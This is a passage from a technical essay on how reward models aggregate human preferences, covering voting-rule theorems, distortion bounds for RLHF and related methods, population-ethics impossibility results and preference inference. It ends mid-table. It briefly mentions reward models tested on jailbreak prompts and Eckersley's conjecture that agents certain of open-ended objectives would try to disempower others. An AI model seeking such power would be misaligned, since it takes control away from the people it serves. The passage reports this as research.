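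Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda order matches the order of average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every reply, with the exception of some unusual distributions. Otherwise, the Borda order can contradict both average utility and the majority's preference. In their example, reply $a$ is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest, $b$ is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and $c$ is worth 2 to everyone. Reply $a$ has the highest average utility, 6 against 2.8 for $b$ and 2 for $c$, and 60% of people prefer it to each alternative. However, $b$ has the highest Borda count, 0.60 against 0.57 for $a$.

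A better voting rule would fix that example, but another theorem in the same paper limits what any rule can do. Suppose $a$ is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, $b$ is worth 3 to half the judges and −1 to the other half, so its average value is 1. In a second population, $b$ is worth 1 to half the judges and −3 to the other half, so its average value is −1. Exactly half the judges prefer $b$ in both populations, so a method that uses only these choices must give the same answer for both, and that answer is wrong for one of them.

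### Reward models that cannot score every reply freely

A real reward model computes its scores from features of the text, so it cannot change one reply's score without affecting others. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study a simple version of this, in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features and each judge's ranking also comes from some set of weights. They test two conditions:

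- *Pareto optimality*: the reward model respects unanimous preferences, as Arrow required.
- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if the majority verdicts on all the pairs fit together into one ranking, and some set of weights produces that ranking, the reward model produces it too.

Even when scores are free, Borda violates the majority condition. For the five judges above, the majority verdicts form the ranking A-B-C, but Borda returns B-A-C. Borda does satisfy Pareto optimality when scores are free. Ge and colleagues prove that the standard method no longer guarantees this when scores are linear. For the Bradley–Terry loss and each of a broad class of other convex loss functions, there are replies and judges for which the best-fitting weights violate both conditions.

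A reward model can reverse a verdict on which everybody agrees. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain this in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* with an example that needs only one judge. In a numerical version of their example, replies have two features, warmth and accuracy, and the judge gives them weights of 0.5 and 1 respectively.

| Reply | Warmth | Accuracy | Judge's score |
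|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $b$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $c$ | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

The judge slightly prefers $c$ to $b$. If the reward model's weight vector must have length 1, the best fit puts almost all the weight on warmth, because warmth clearly separates $a$ from the other two, and two of the three comparisons involve $a$. The reward model then scores $c$ just below $b$. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit on the weights to a budget. Comparisons that are common, or that involve big differences in features, have more influence over how the fit distributes the weight.

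With several judges, disagreement limits the weights even if the developer doesn't. When judges disagree about a pair, a large gap between its two scores contradicts some of them whichever item scores higher, and the loss function penalises this. The weights therefore stay small, and the model can rank two items in the wrong order when the difference between them is small, even if all the judges agree.

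Disagreement among judges doesn't make this failure inevitable, because a different rule avoids it. Ge and colleagues' rule considers only rankings that some set of weights can produce and that respect every unanimous verdict. At least one such ranking always exists, because each judge's own ranking qualifies. Among the replies that can come first in such a ranking, the rule picks the one with the highest *Copeland score*, the number of other replies that a reply beats by majority. It then fills second place and each later place in the same way. The rule satisfies both conditions, and a computer can carry it out by solving a moderate number of small linear programs. Requiring the ranking to respect unanimous verdicts is necessary, because Ge and colleagues also prove that any linear rule that uses only majority verdicts will sometimes contradict a unanimous one.

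They say that their results are theoretical and that they did not aim to outperform RLHF. Their rule requires the majority verdict on every pair, which a developer would have to estimate from samples. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) takes a more practical approach, presenting an algorithm that violates the two conditions less often than a linear Bradley–Terry model on synthetic and real preference data. Making it efficient for large numbers of replies is still an open problem.

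Hollender and Kraiczy find that replacing the linear reward model with a more flexible one does not remove the problem in the worst case. For polynomials of any fixed degree, there are replies and judges for which the best fit violates both conditions. For neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, and a suitable bound on their parameters, the best fit can still violate Pareto optimality. Three judges and two features are enough in each case. However, the polynomial proof fixes the degree $d$ first and then builds an example with $d(d+1)+2$ replies, so it doesn't show that a very flexible model will fail on a given set of replies.

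Hollender and Kraiczy also show that, under suitable assumptions, linear reward models regain Pareto optimality, though not majority consistency, if the comparisons point equally in all directions of the feature space and all have the same length. Real data are far from meeting these conditions, but developers choose which comparisons to collect and how to weight them. Hollender and Kraiczy think Pareto optimality matters most when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, because a large crowd of people rarely agrees unanimously on anything. With two principles, a violation means that a reply can be both less helpful and more toxic than another and still get the higher reward.

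### Measuring how much a method can lose

A rule either satisfies an axiom or violates it, but a violation may harm people a great deal or hardly at all. A bound on the harm is therefore more useful than an axiom for choosing between rules, provided that one accepts how the bound measures harm.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure it by average utility. The *distortion* of a method is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average and the average the method delivers:

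$$\mathrm{dist}(f)=\sup_{\text{populations}}\ \frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility under } f}.$$

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that in the worst population, people get half of what they could have had. If the method must keep the language model within some KL divergence of its starting point, its result is compared with that of the best policy within the same limit.

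The model assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that one person's 0.5 counts as much as another's. This gives utilities a common unit, which ordinary RLHF data lack. The model covers a single prompt with unlimited comparisons. Each person prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(x)-u(y)))$, so people choose more consistently as $\beta$ grows. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.) For someone who picks the worst possible reply over the best one 1% of the time, $\beta$ is about 4.6.

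They compare RLHF with two other methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. It is equivalent to RLHF in this setting. *Nash learning from human feedback* looks for a policy that wins at least half the time, on average, against every other permitted policy. Without a KL limit, it gives the same result as a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which produces the 50–40–10 lottery for Mishra's judges and always picks A for the five judges above.

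| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At least about $\beta$ for large $\beta$, at most of order $\beta^2$ | At least exponential in $\beta$ |
| Nash learning | About $\beta/2$ | About $\beta/2$ |
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least about $\beta/2$ | At least about $\beta/2$ |

The value given as "about $\beta/2$" is exactly $\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$, which is 2.34 when $\beta$ is 4.6. The upper bound for RLHF without a KL limit is the square of this, about 5.5.

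The last row of the table is an impossibility result, which an example helps explain. Suppose 1% of people value reply $a$ at 1 and every other reply at 0, while the remaining 99% value $a$ at 0 and every other reply at about 0.0043. When $a$ is compared with another reply, the 1% choose $a$ 99% of the time, and the rest very slightly prefer the other reply. These effects cancel, so $a$ wins exactly half its comparisons, as does every other reply. If there are many replies, no method can pick out $a$ from such data, although its average utility is 2.34 times as high as any other's. This happens because the logistic curve flattens out for strong preferences, so someone who cares 200 times as much does not produce 200 times as much evidence.

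If each person makes several comparisons, a method might find $a$ from the pattern in individual people's answers. The bound still holds for RLHF, Nash learning and every other method that gives no more than an equal share of probability to a reply that loses to all the others.

The guarantee for Nash learning holds because its policy $\pi$ wins at least half the time against the best policy $\pi^*$, and this win rate exceeds one half by at most $\beta\left(\frac14 U(\pi)-\ell\, U(\pi^*)\right)$, where $U$ is average utility and $\ell=(\sigma(\beta)-\frac12)/\beta$. The bracketed expression therefore cannot be negative, so $U(\pi^*)/U(\pi)$ is at most $1/(4\ell)$, the exact value given above.

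RLHF does so much worse under a KL limit because its reward scores depend on how often each pair of replies is compared in the data. In the proof, nearly all comparisons involve a very common reply $c$. Most people like $c$ best, get a little value from $a$ and none from $b$, while a tiny minority likes only $b$. Both $a$ and $b$ usually lose to $c$, but if the minority is a suitable size, $b$ loses slightly less often and so gets a higher reward than $a$. This ranking does no harm if the chatbot can learn to say $c$. But if the starting model almost never says $c$ and the KL limit keeps it that way, training can only shift the chatbot between $a$ and $b$, and it favours $b$, which only the tiny minority likes.

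That example needs the compared replies to differ greatly from what the starting model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether RLHF can do as badly when the two match, but they show that its distortion can be arbitrarily large, even for a fixed $\beta$, if the replies in a pair are not drawn independently. They point out that the rankings on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by users' votes, may have a similar weakness, because it fits the same Bradley–Terry formula and deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

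The figure of 2.34 depends on a guess about how consistent people are. At a $\beta$ of 10, the best possible guarantee is about 5. The guarantee gets worse as people become more consistent, because inconsistent choices carry information about how much people care. Somebody who wavers between two replies probably doesn't care much which one wins. If everyone always chose the reply they preferred, the data would contain no information about how strongly they preferred it. Older results in voting theory assume that people do choose this way, and they give a distortion that grows at least with the square root of the number of alternatives, even for lotteries. A language model has so many possible replies that such a guarantee would be worthless.

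### Judges who exaggerate

All these results assume honest answers, but Borda gives judges a reason to lie. If the three judges who like A best report A-C-B, B drops to 4 points and A wins with 6. If the other two respond by reporting C-B-A, C wins with 7 points, although all five judges really prefer B to C.

A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can ever do better by misreporting their preferences. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, look for such rules in a setting with linear utilities, where person $n$ has feature weights $\theta_n$. Each question the deployed model faces offers two replies, whose features differ by a vector $\alpha_z$. They summarise a model with weights $\theta$ by its *impact*, an average over questions:

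$$\psi(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_z\left[\alpha_z\left(\sigma(\alpha_z\cdot\theta)-\tfrac12\right)\right].$$

The welfare person $n$ gets from the model, relative to tossing a coin on every question, is $\theta_n\cdot\psi$. The achievable impacts form a convex set, so finding the model with the highest average welfare is a standard linear optimisation problem.

In these terms, a strategyproof rule works like a menu. Other people's reports determine which impacts are available to a person, and the rule picks the one that ranks highest in that person's own report, so lying can't get them a better one. Nobody has an explicit list of all such rules, but Wojtowicz and colleagues identify two kinds. The first holds a separate vote on each question and counts only which reply each person prefers, not how strongly they prefer it. The second picks a person at random and follows their preferences. A developer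 needn't draw lots, since a single model can give everyone the same expected welfare as the lottery. Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem doesn't apply to these rules because linear utilities restrict the preferences people can have and because one of the rules uses chance.

Both rules remove the incentive to lie by ignoring how strongly people feel, so they can choose an option with a lower average value. In the version of the five-judge example where B has an average value of 0.94 and A has 0.6, a majority vote chooses A. Following a randomly chosen judge's favourite gives A three times in five and B twice in five, for an average value of about 0.74. To get 0.94, the developer has to ask the judges how strongly they feel and hope that they answer truthfully.

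### Failures that better data can remove

Some apparent disagreements exist only because the reward model lacks information. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to American colleges. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. The reward model learns to score replies about the grants poorly, so the chatbot stops mentioning them, even to students who need the money.

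A different voting rule wouldn't help here. With two options and a clear majority for one of them, Borda, Copeland and maximal lotteries all pick the majority's choice. But the students don't really disagree, because none of them minds what the chatbot tells somebody else. If the reward model were given a student's income, it could learn to score the grant information highly for those who need it. The decision about the "Napalm Girl" photograph has no such solution, because the picture either stays up or is removed for everybody.

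A company can also create a conflict by pooling answers to different questions. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons in which some labels recorded the more helpful reply and others the more harmless one. They then tested the models on 187 pairs of replies to *jailbreak* prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each pair had one safe reply and one harmful one.

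| Reward model | Prefers the harmful reply | Accuracy in judging helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model in the last row estimates a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score, and uses the bottom of the range to rate the reply. A reply that is very helpful by one standard and terrible by the other therefore scores badly. This roughly halved the rate of harmful choices and slightly reduced accuracy. The experiment is limited as evidence about real chatbots, because the researchers tested the reward models without training a chatbot on them. They also had another language model relabel half of the data, since the prompts otherwise revealed which standard applied.

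Cautious scoring is also an aggregation rule, and it gives something close to a veto to whichever standard or group of people rates a reply worst. Whether that is right depends on the disagreement itself. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximise average welfare subject to a limit on the harm to any person or group, or to protect the worst-off person, but somebody has to choose the limit. In the version of the five-judge example where B is worth little to anyone, A gives the higher average, 0.6 against 0.14, but leaves two people with nothing, while B gives everyone at least 0.1. Even a developer who knew all of these values exactly would still have to decide whether the average or the worst-off person's welfare matters more.

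## Population ethics theorems and the case against a single objective function

Decisions about welfare become harder when they also affect how many people will exist. Population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people, has its own impossibility theorems. Eckersley uses them to argue that AI systems that make high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have a utility function.

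A *utility function* gives every outcome a number, so it ranks any two outcomes as better and worse or as equally good. Eckersley is mainly concerned with systems that routinely make tradeoffs between people's lives or health, such as autonomous weapons or a program that allocates doctors' time and laboratory tests. He is less worried about self-driving cars that must choose whom to hit, a situation he considers very rare. The medical program might score its options in quality-adjusted life years, the measure that Britain's National Health Service uses to value a year of life according to its quality. Eckersley holds that the theorems apply to this measure and to any replacement for it.

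Measuring everyone's welfare on a common scale lets a developer escape Arrow's theorem, but it doesn't solve this problem. The conflict here is between principles that a single person may hold, so it remains even if the measurements are exact and undisputed. It also doesn't help to deny that welfare is precisely measurable, as one proposal does to dissolve the paradoxes. In *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*, Arrhenius answers that proposal with a theorem that needs much weaker assumptions about measurement.

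### Four principles that cannot all hold

In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit described what he called the *Repugnant Conclusion*: for any population of people with excellent lives, there is a better population in which everyone's life is barely worth living, provided that it is large enough. Anyone who ranks populations by adding up welfare has to accept this. Gustaf Arrhenius later proved a series of theorems about the price of avoiding it. The simpler of the two that Eckersley uses has four conditions, each of which assumes that other things are equal:

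- *Quality*: at least one perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
- *Dominance Addition*: raising the welfare of everyone in a population and adding people whose lives are worth living does not make the population worse.
- *Inequality Aversion*: take any three welfare levels and any number of people at the highest. There is some larger number of people at the lowest level such that putting both groups on the middle level would be at least as good as leaving them unequal.
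- *Egalitarian Dominance*: if two perfectly equal populations have the same size, the one with higher welfare is better.

Let 0 be the level of a life that is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it, and let levels 1 to 3 count as very low. Suppose that a million people at level 100 are a population of the kind that Quality promises, and compare four populations:

- Few: a million people at 100.
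- Mixed: the same million people at 101, plus 199 million others at 1.
- Twos: 200 million people at 2.
- Threes: 200 million people at 3.

*Proof.* The steps follow the short version by Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*.

1. Mixed is at least as good as Few, by Dominance Addition.
2. Twos is at least as good as Mixed, by Inequality Aversion.
3. Threes is better than Twos, by Egalitarian Dominance.
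4. By transitivity, Threes is better than Few. But Quality makes Few at least as good as Threes, which is a contradiction.

The figure of 199 million is only an illustration. Under Inequality Aversion, some number is large enough, and the proof works even if that number is a trillion. The condition is weaker than its name suggests. Arrhenius, in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, points out that it permits a theory on which a hundred people must each rise from 0 to 10 to make up for one person's fall from 20 to 10. The condition mainly rules out theories that give the best-off absolute priority.

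A complete ranking of the four populations is easy to find. It just has to break one of the conditions.

| What the system maximises | Few | Mixed | Twos | Threes | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 100 million | 300 million | 400 million | 600 million | Quality |
| Average welfare | 100 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | Dominance Addition |
| Welfare of the best-off | 100 | 101 | 2 | 3 | Inequality Aversion |

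The other theorem Eckersley uses comes from *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (Arrhenius, 2000). In Eckersley's summary, every complete ranking implies at least one of six unwelcome conclusions. One is the *Sadistic Conclusion*, that adding a few tormented people can be better than adding many people with lives worth living. Maximising average welfare leads to this conclusion, because adding a million people at 50 to Few lowers the average from 100 to 75, while adding one person at −1,000 lowers it by about a thousandth of a unit.

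### Five ways to respond

Eckersley considers five responses. A developer might say that today's systems make small decisions and will never have to choose between Few and Threes. He replies that the same tensions already exist in bureaucratic decisions and in the software that supports them, and that a chain of small decisions can unintentionally violate a principle. Human oversight helps, but people miss important principles and often fail to question what the software recommends.

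The developer might instead let the system learn its values from people, without writing down an objective. This doesn't help if the system learns a single score for each outcome, because the scores still form a complete ranking. The supervisors' own choices may also go in a circle. Suppose they see only the four pairs in the proof, each equally often, and follow the relevant condition equally reliably each time. Every population then wins against one neighbour and loses to the other, so a Bradley–Terry fit gives all four the same score. The reward model would rate 200 million people at level 2 as highly as 200 million at level 3, although this was the easiest of the four comparisons.

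A third idea is a better tradeoff, such as multiplying the average by a weight and adding it to the total. With a weight of one million, Few scores 200 million, half from each part, but Threes scores 603 million. With a weight of 100 million, Few scores 10.1 billion, but four billion people at level 3 score 12.3 billion. Whatever the weight, the total outweighs the average once the population is large enough. Eckersley also considers a "parliament" in which moral theories vote, and formulas that favour whichever objective is doing worst. He says that versions of the exchange-rate problem affect these too, and that none of them avoids the theorems.

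The developer could instead accept one of the unwelcome conclusions. Eckersley calls this irresponsible at present, because the question is so uncertain and there is no political consensus about which conclusion to accept. He prefers a fifth response, building the uncertainty into the objective.

### Objectives that leave some comparisons open

One way to do this is with a *partial order*, which can rank one outcome above another, rank them equal, or leave them incomparable. Eckersley has in mind a supervisor who is torn between two options. The supervisor knows all the facts and doesn't think the options are equally good, but can't trade one consideration against the other.

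He proves that a partial order must leave at least two comparisons in the cycle open. Suppose the conditions require

$$w_1\le w_2\le\dots\le w_n\le w_1,$$

where at least one step is strict, and suppose that only the last comparison, between $w_n$ and $w_1$, is open. The other steps still hold, so by transitivity $w_1\le w_n$. The two outcomes are therefore comparable after all, which contradicts the assumption. Since the numbering can start anywhere in the cycle, the same argument applies to every other step.

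Eckersley mentions a theory by the philosopher John Broome as a plausible example of an uncertain objective. In a simple version, adding a person improves the world only if that person's welfare exceeds a neutral level, which is vague and could be, for example, anywhere between 0 and 10. A population's score comes from subtracting the neutral level from each person's welfare and adding up the results. One population counts as better than another only if it scores higher at every neutral level in the range.

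| Neutral level | Few | Mixed | Twos | Threes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million | 300 million | 400 million | 600 million |
| 10 | 90 million | −1,700 million | −1,600 million | −1,400 million |

Threes beats Twos and Twos beats Mixed throughout the range. Few has the lowest score at one end of the range and the highest at the other, so it is incomparable with the rest. The two steps of the cycle that involve Few, against Mixed and against Threes, are therefore the only ones left open.

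This does not make the four conditions compatible. Quality, Egalitarian Dominance and Inequality Aversion make Few at least as good as Threes, Threes better than Twos, and Twos at least as good as Mixed. Few is then better than Mixed, which Dominance Addition forbids. The argument does not assume that every pair is comparable, and Thomas assumes only that the ranking is transitive and reflexive. In the example with the vague neutral level, Quality is false because Few is not at least as good as Threes, although it is not worse either. Eckersley calls this "uncertain satisfaction" of the condition rather than a violation, but the condition is still not met. His case for partial orders therefore depends on a further judgement that leaving a comparison open is a smaller fault than getting it wrong.

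That may be so when a few people lose a great deal and many people gain a little, as in the step from Mixed to Twos. Parfit hoped to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by calling such comparisons imprecise. But Arrhenius shows that a longer series of smaller steps also leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. The series starts with a population at 100. The first step raises those people to 101 and adds a larger group at 95, and the second puts everyone at 99. These two steps repeat until everybody is at a very low level. In each levelling step, the best-off lose 2 units and a larger group gains 4. It is hard to believe that the populations before and after such a step are incomparable, however many people gain, but anyone who keeps both Quality and Dominance Addition has to say that about at least one step.

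Incomparability can also spread too far, a problem Arrhenius describes with Broome's word "greedy". Suppose the neutral level ranges from 0 to 10, and a plan takes one unit of welfare from each of the million people in Few and adds a million new people at level 5. The plan changes the score by +4 million if the neutral level is 0 and by −6 million if it is 10, so it is not worse than leaving things alone, although it harms everyone who already exists.

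### Probabilities over rankings

Eckersley also proposes giving the system probabilities, for instance a 70% chance that one outcome is better and a 30% chance that the other is. One interpretation is that a correct complete ranking exists but nobody knows what it is. He proves that if the conditions form a cycle of $n$ comparisons, at least one condition has a chance of $1/n$ or more of being violated, whatever probabilities are chosen.

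Every complete ranking violates at least one of the $n$ comparisons, so the chances of violation add up to at least 1 and cannot all be smaller than $1/n$. For the four populations, some condition therefore has at least a 25% chance of being violated. To get all four chances down to 25%, the system would have to assign a 25% probability to 200 million people at level 2 being better than 200 million at level 3. If it gives that possibility zero probability, one of the other three conditions has at least a one-in-three chance of being violated. Longer cycles give weaker bounds. A cycle of 200 small steps guarantees only that some step has at least a 0.5% chance of being violated.

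A system that assigns probabilities to objectives can produce the same cycle of majorities as Mishra's judges. Suppose it gives a probability of one third to each of the three objectives in the earlier table (total, average and best-off). The probability is then two thirds that Mixed is better than Few, two thirds that Twos is better than Mixed, one that Threes is better than Twos, and two thirds that Few is better than Threes. If the system always switches to an option that is more likely than not to be better, it will switch forever.

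Eckersley's suggested rules avoid the loop by comparing all the options at once. Under one rule, a system could take the action most likely to be best if its probability exceeds the runner-up's by some margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. In this example, Few, Mixed and Threes are each one third likely to be best, so the system would ask for supervision, and the supervisor would face the problem that the philosophers couldn't solve. Another rule chooses at random among actions that are likely enough to be best. He argues that this at least avoids always favouring the same objective, which is more reassuring over thousands of modest decisions than for a single irreversible one.

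He also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents with open-ended objectives they are certain about will almost always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain objectives will not do so unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives. But an agent that doesn't know whether to maximise total welfare, average welfare or the welfare of the best-off might expect more control to help with all three.

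### Acting when options are incomparable

A system with a partial order still has to act when it can't rank its options. Eckersley lists doing nothing, asking a human, choosing at random, searching for a clearly better option, treating the options as equally good, and doing research to break the tie. He admits that none of these is ideal. In a hospital, doing nothing is also a decision, because a patient goes without treatment while the program waits.

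A less obvious flaw in treating incomparable options as equally good is that a series of switches between them can leave someone worse off. In an example of Parfit's that Arrhenius quotes, being a writer may be no better than being a doctor, and being a doctor no better than being a slightly less successful writer. An adviser who treats incomparable careers as equal could move someone from the first to the second and then to the third, which is clearly worse than the first. A system could prevent this by keeping a record of the options already given up, but its choices would then depend on its history as well as on the options available.

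A partial order is more useful than no verdict at all. Arrhenius (2022), in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, discusses a theory on which no action is right or wrong when the options form a cycle. He objects that if a further option gives everybody a terrible life, choosing it still isn't wrong on this theory. A partial order can exclude that option as worse than the others and leave the choice among the rest open.

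### Whether a system needs to rank every population

A chatbot's reward model scores replies and a triage program scores treatments, so neither has to rank every possible population. The theorem assumes a ranking that covers populations of any size, as Arrhenius makes explicit, and without that assumption the cycle may never form. Suppose a system only compares populations of at most 30 million people. At level 3, their total welfare is at most 90 million, less than Few's 100 million, so a system that adds up welfare satisfies Quality within this range. It violates Inequality Aversion, but only because that condition requires more people than the range allows. To make up for a million people falling from 101 to 2, at least 99 million would have to rise from 1 to 2.

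Even with larger populations, a system might choose without ranking. It could have rules about which options are wrong, and these rules could depend on what else is available. In *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, Arrhenius proves that the conflict returns. His conditions concern choices, and he replaces Inequality Aversion with a stronger egalitarian principle. Suppose all four populations are available:

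1. Choosing Twos is wrong, because Threes has the same number of people and they are all better off.
2. If choosing Twos is wrong, so is choosing Mixed, which has the same number of people, a lower average and more inequality.
3. If choosing Mixed is wrong, so is choosing Few, by a version of Dominance Addition.
4. If choosing Few is wrong, so is choosing Threes, by a version of Quality.

Every option is now wrong. Arrhenius finds this unacceptable, since it should at least be logically possible to avoid doing wrong, so one of the conditions must be dropped. For example, with the vague neutral level, a system that rejects only options worse than some other option would allow both Few and Threes. The argument fails for this system at step 3, because the system rejects Mixed, which is worse than Threes, without rejecting Few.

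How much this matters in practice depends on whether a system affects how many people will exist. Climate policy does, but a program that assigns scanner appointments to a fixed list of patients hardly ever does. In *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics*, Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2020) quote Broome's complaint that the uncertainty prevents us from working out what to do, although "climate change will not wait while we sort ourselves out". They ask whether policymakers need to resolve the paradoxes at all. If several theories recommend the same policy, their disagreement about Few and Threes does not affect the decision.

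### Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion

The theorem gives no reason for uncertainty to somebody who rejects Quality outright, as Huemer (2008) does in *In Defence of Repugnance*. His argument resembles the proof above, with 99 million added people and a direct step from the mixed population to one at level 3, but he takes it to prove that the Repugnant Conclusion is true. He defends the first step by asking who could object to it, since the original million gain a unit each and the newcomers would rather have a life slightly worth living than none.

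Huemer also offers two explanations for why the conclusion feels wrong. People tend to compare two worlds by imagining living in each and asking which they would prefer, and this ignores how many others get to live. They are also bad at imagining large numbers, so a million and a billion feel much the same. Parfit (2016) replied that we don't need to picture a vast number to understand the belief that *no* number of barely worthwhile lives would be better than many excellent ones.

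Other philosophers make the weaker claim that a theory can be acceptable even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius (2011), in *The impossibility of a satisfactory population ethics*, answers both groups with a theorem that replaces Quality with a condition he considers harder to reject. The new condition is closely related to avoiding the *Very Repugnant Conclusion*, the claim that a population with many terrible lives and enough barely worthwhile ones is better than a population of excellent lives. Thomas found a mistake in the proof and could prove only a slightly weaker result, though he thinks its conclusion is not much less repugnant.

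Adding up welfare also leads to the Very Repugnant Conclusion. A million people at −100 and 70 million at level 3 have a total welfare of 110 million, compared with 100 million for Few. A developer who agrees with Huemer and builds a system to maximise total welfare must therefore accept this conclusion too, or add a constraint that rules it out.

Eckersley reasonably objects that no political consensus supports such a choice, but the objection also applies to his own proposal. Leaving Few and Threes incomparable contradicts both Huemer, who thinks Threes is better, and everyone who thinks Few is obviously better.

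## Why behaviour alone does not reveal a person's values

Developers who cannot agree on the right principles might try to infer a person's values from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that any behaviour fits every possible set of values unless the observer assumes something about how the person makes decisions. Their result resembles the older *no-free-lunch theorems*, which concern learning in general.

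### Learning without assumptions

Suppose Clara has either cake (C) or salad (S) for lunch on each of three days, and an observer predicts each choice from the earlier ones. A prediction rule must give a prediction for each of the seven possible records of earlier choices: the empty one, two after one day and four after two days. That makes 2⁷ = 128 possible rules. The table compares two of them, Repeat and Switch. Both predict cake on the first day. After that, Repeat predicts whatever Clara ate the day before, and Switch predicts the opposite.

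| What Clara eats | Errors by Repeat | Errors by Switch |
|---|---|---|
| CCC | 0 | 2 |
| CCS | 1 | 1 |
| CSC | 2 | 0 |
| CSS | 1 | 1 |
| SCC | 2 | 2 |
| SCS | 3 | 1 |
| SSC | 2 | 2 |
| SSS | 1 | 3 |

Each rule makes no errors on one sequence, one error on three, two on three, and three on one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, use an example of the same size, about whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty, and note that every possible rule has this record. For any rule, exactly one sequence produces a given pattern of right and wrong predictions, such as right-wrong-right, because the rule's prediction and the pattern together determine what Clara must eat each day. Every rule therefore produces each of the eight patterns once, so all rules have the same error counts.

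If all eight sequences are equally likely, every rule makes an average of 1.5 errors in three days, the same as tossing a coin. In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved more general versions of this result for classification, where a program learns from labelled examples how to label new cases. Every learning algorithm has the same expected error on cases it has not seen, averaged uniformly over all possible labellings of the cases.

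This result depends largely on the uniform average, which makes each lunch a fresh toss of a fair coin, so Clara's past choices contain no information about her next one. If instead her first lunch is a coin toss but she then repeats the previous day's choice 90% of the time, Repeat makes 0.7 errors on average and Switch makes 2.3. Critics whom Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite describe the uniform case as a universe in which learning is impossible, so it is unsurprising that all methods do equally badly there. Wolpert replied that anyone who thinks their favourite algorithm is better suited to the real world has to show it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer, reasonably, that he has not justified the uniform distribution either.

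They defend a weaker statement that needs no average: for any learner that uses only data, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other learner does well. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proves results of this kind for infinite sequences. A rule succeeds on a sequence if it makes no more mistakes after some point. Its predictions match the rest of the sequence from then on, so the rule and a finite beginning together determine the whole sequence. The finite beginnings can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but the infinite sequences cannot, so each rule fails on vastly more sequences than it succeeds on. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that some rules in Belot's setting are still better than others, because they succeed on every sequence the others do and on further ones too, though no rule is best.

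A learner therefore needs an *inductive bias*, a tendency to favour some patterns over others. In many standard methods, the user supplies this bias as a model, and learning theory guarantees that these methods do well relative to that model. Without a specific model, the usual general-purpose bias is Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) is in Google Maps, where researchers used 110 million trips to fit a 360-million-parameter model of drivers' route preferences. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. Developers want a reward function when a program has to outperform the people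 it learned from or cope with situations that nobody demonstrated, but a program that only imitates drivers doesn't need one.

Behaviour leaves the reward open even if the person is perfectly rational. Suppose a commuter always turns left at a junction and buys a bun at the bakery on that road. Perhaps he values the bun, or perhaps he just values turning left. Rawat and Rust give the general formula for swapping one such explanation for another:

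$$r_h(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,h(s')-h(s).$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in situation $s$, $p(s'|s,a)$ is the probability that situation $s'$ comes next, $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, and $h$ is any function of the situation. If the bun is worth 1 and $h$ is 1 at the bakery and 0 elsewhere, the reward for the bun drops to 0 and the reward for the left turn becomes $\gamma$, but the commuter's best policy stays the same.

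The two explanations predict different behaviour if the bakery moves to the road on the right. Rawat and Rust report a theorem that an observer can identify a rational agent's rewards, up to a constant, by watching it in two environments that work differently enough. If the agent is irrational, even watching it in both environments may not help identify its rewards.

### A planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function $R$ gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1. The *planner* $p$ turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair $(p,R)$ is *compatible* with the person's policy $\pi$ when $p(R)=\pi$.

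Suppose Clara now always takes cake over salad. At least three pairs are compatible with this:

| Clara's planner | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | What she takes |
|---|---|---|---|
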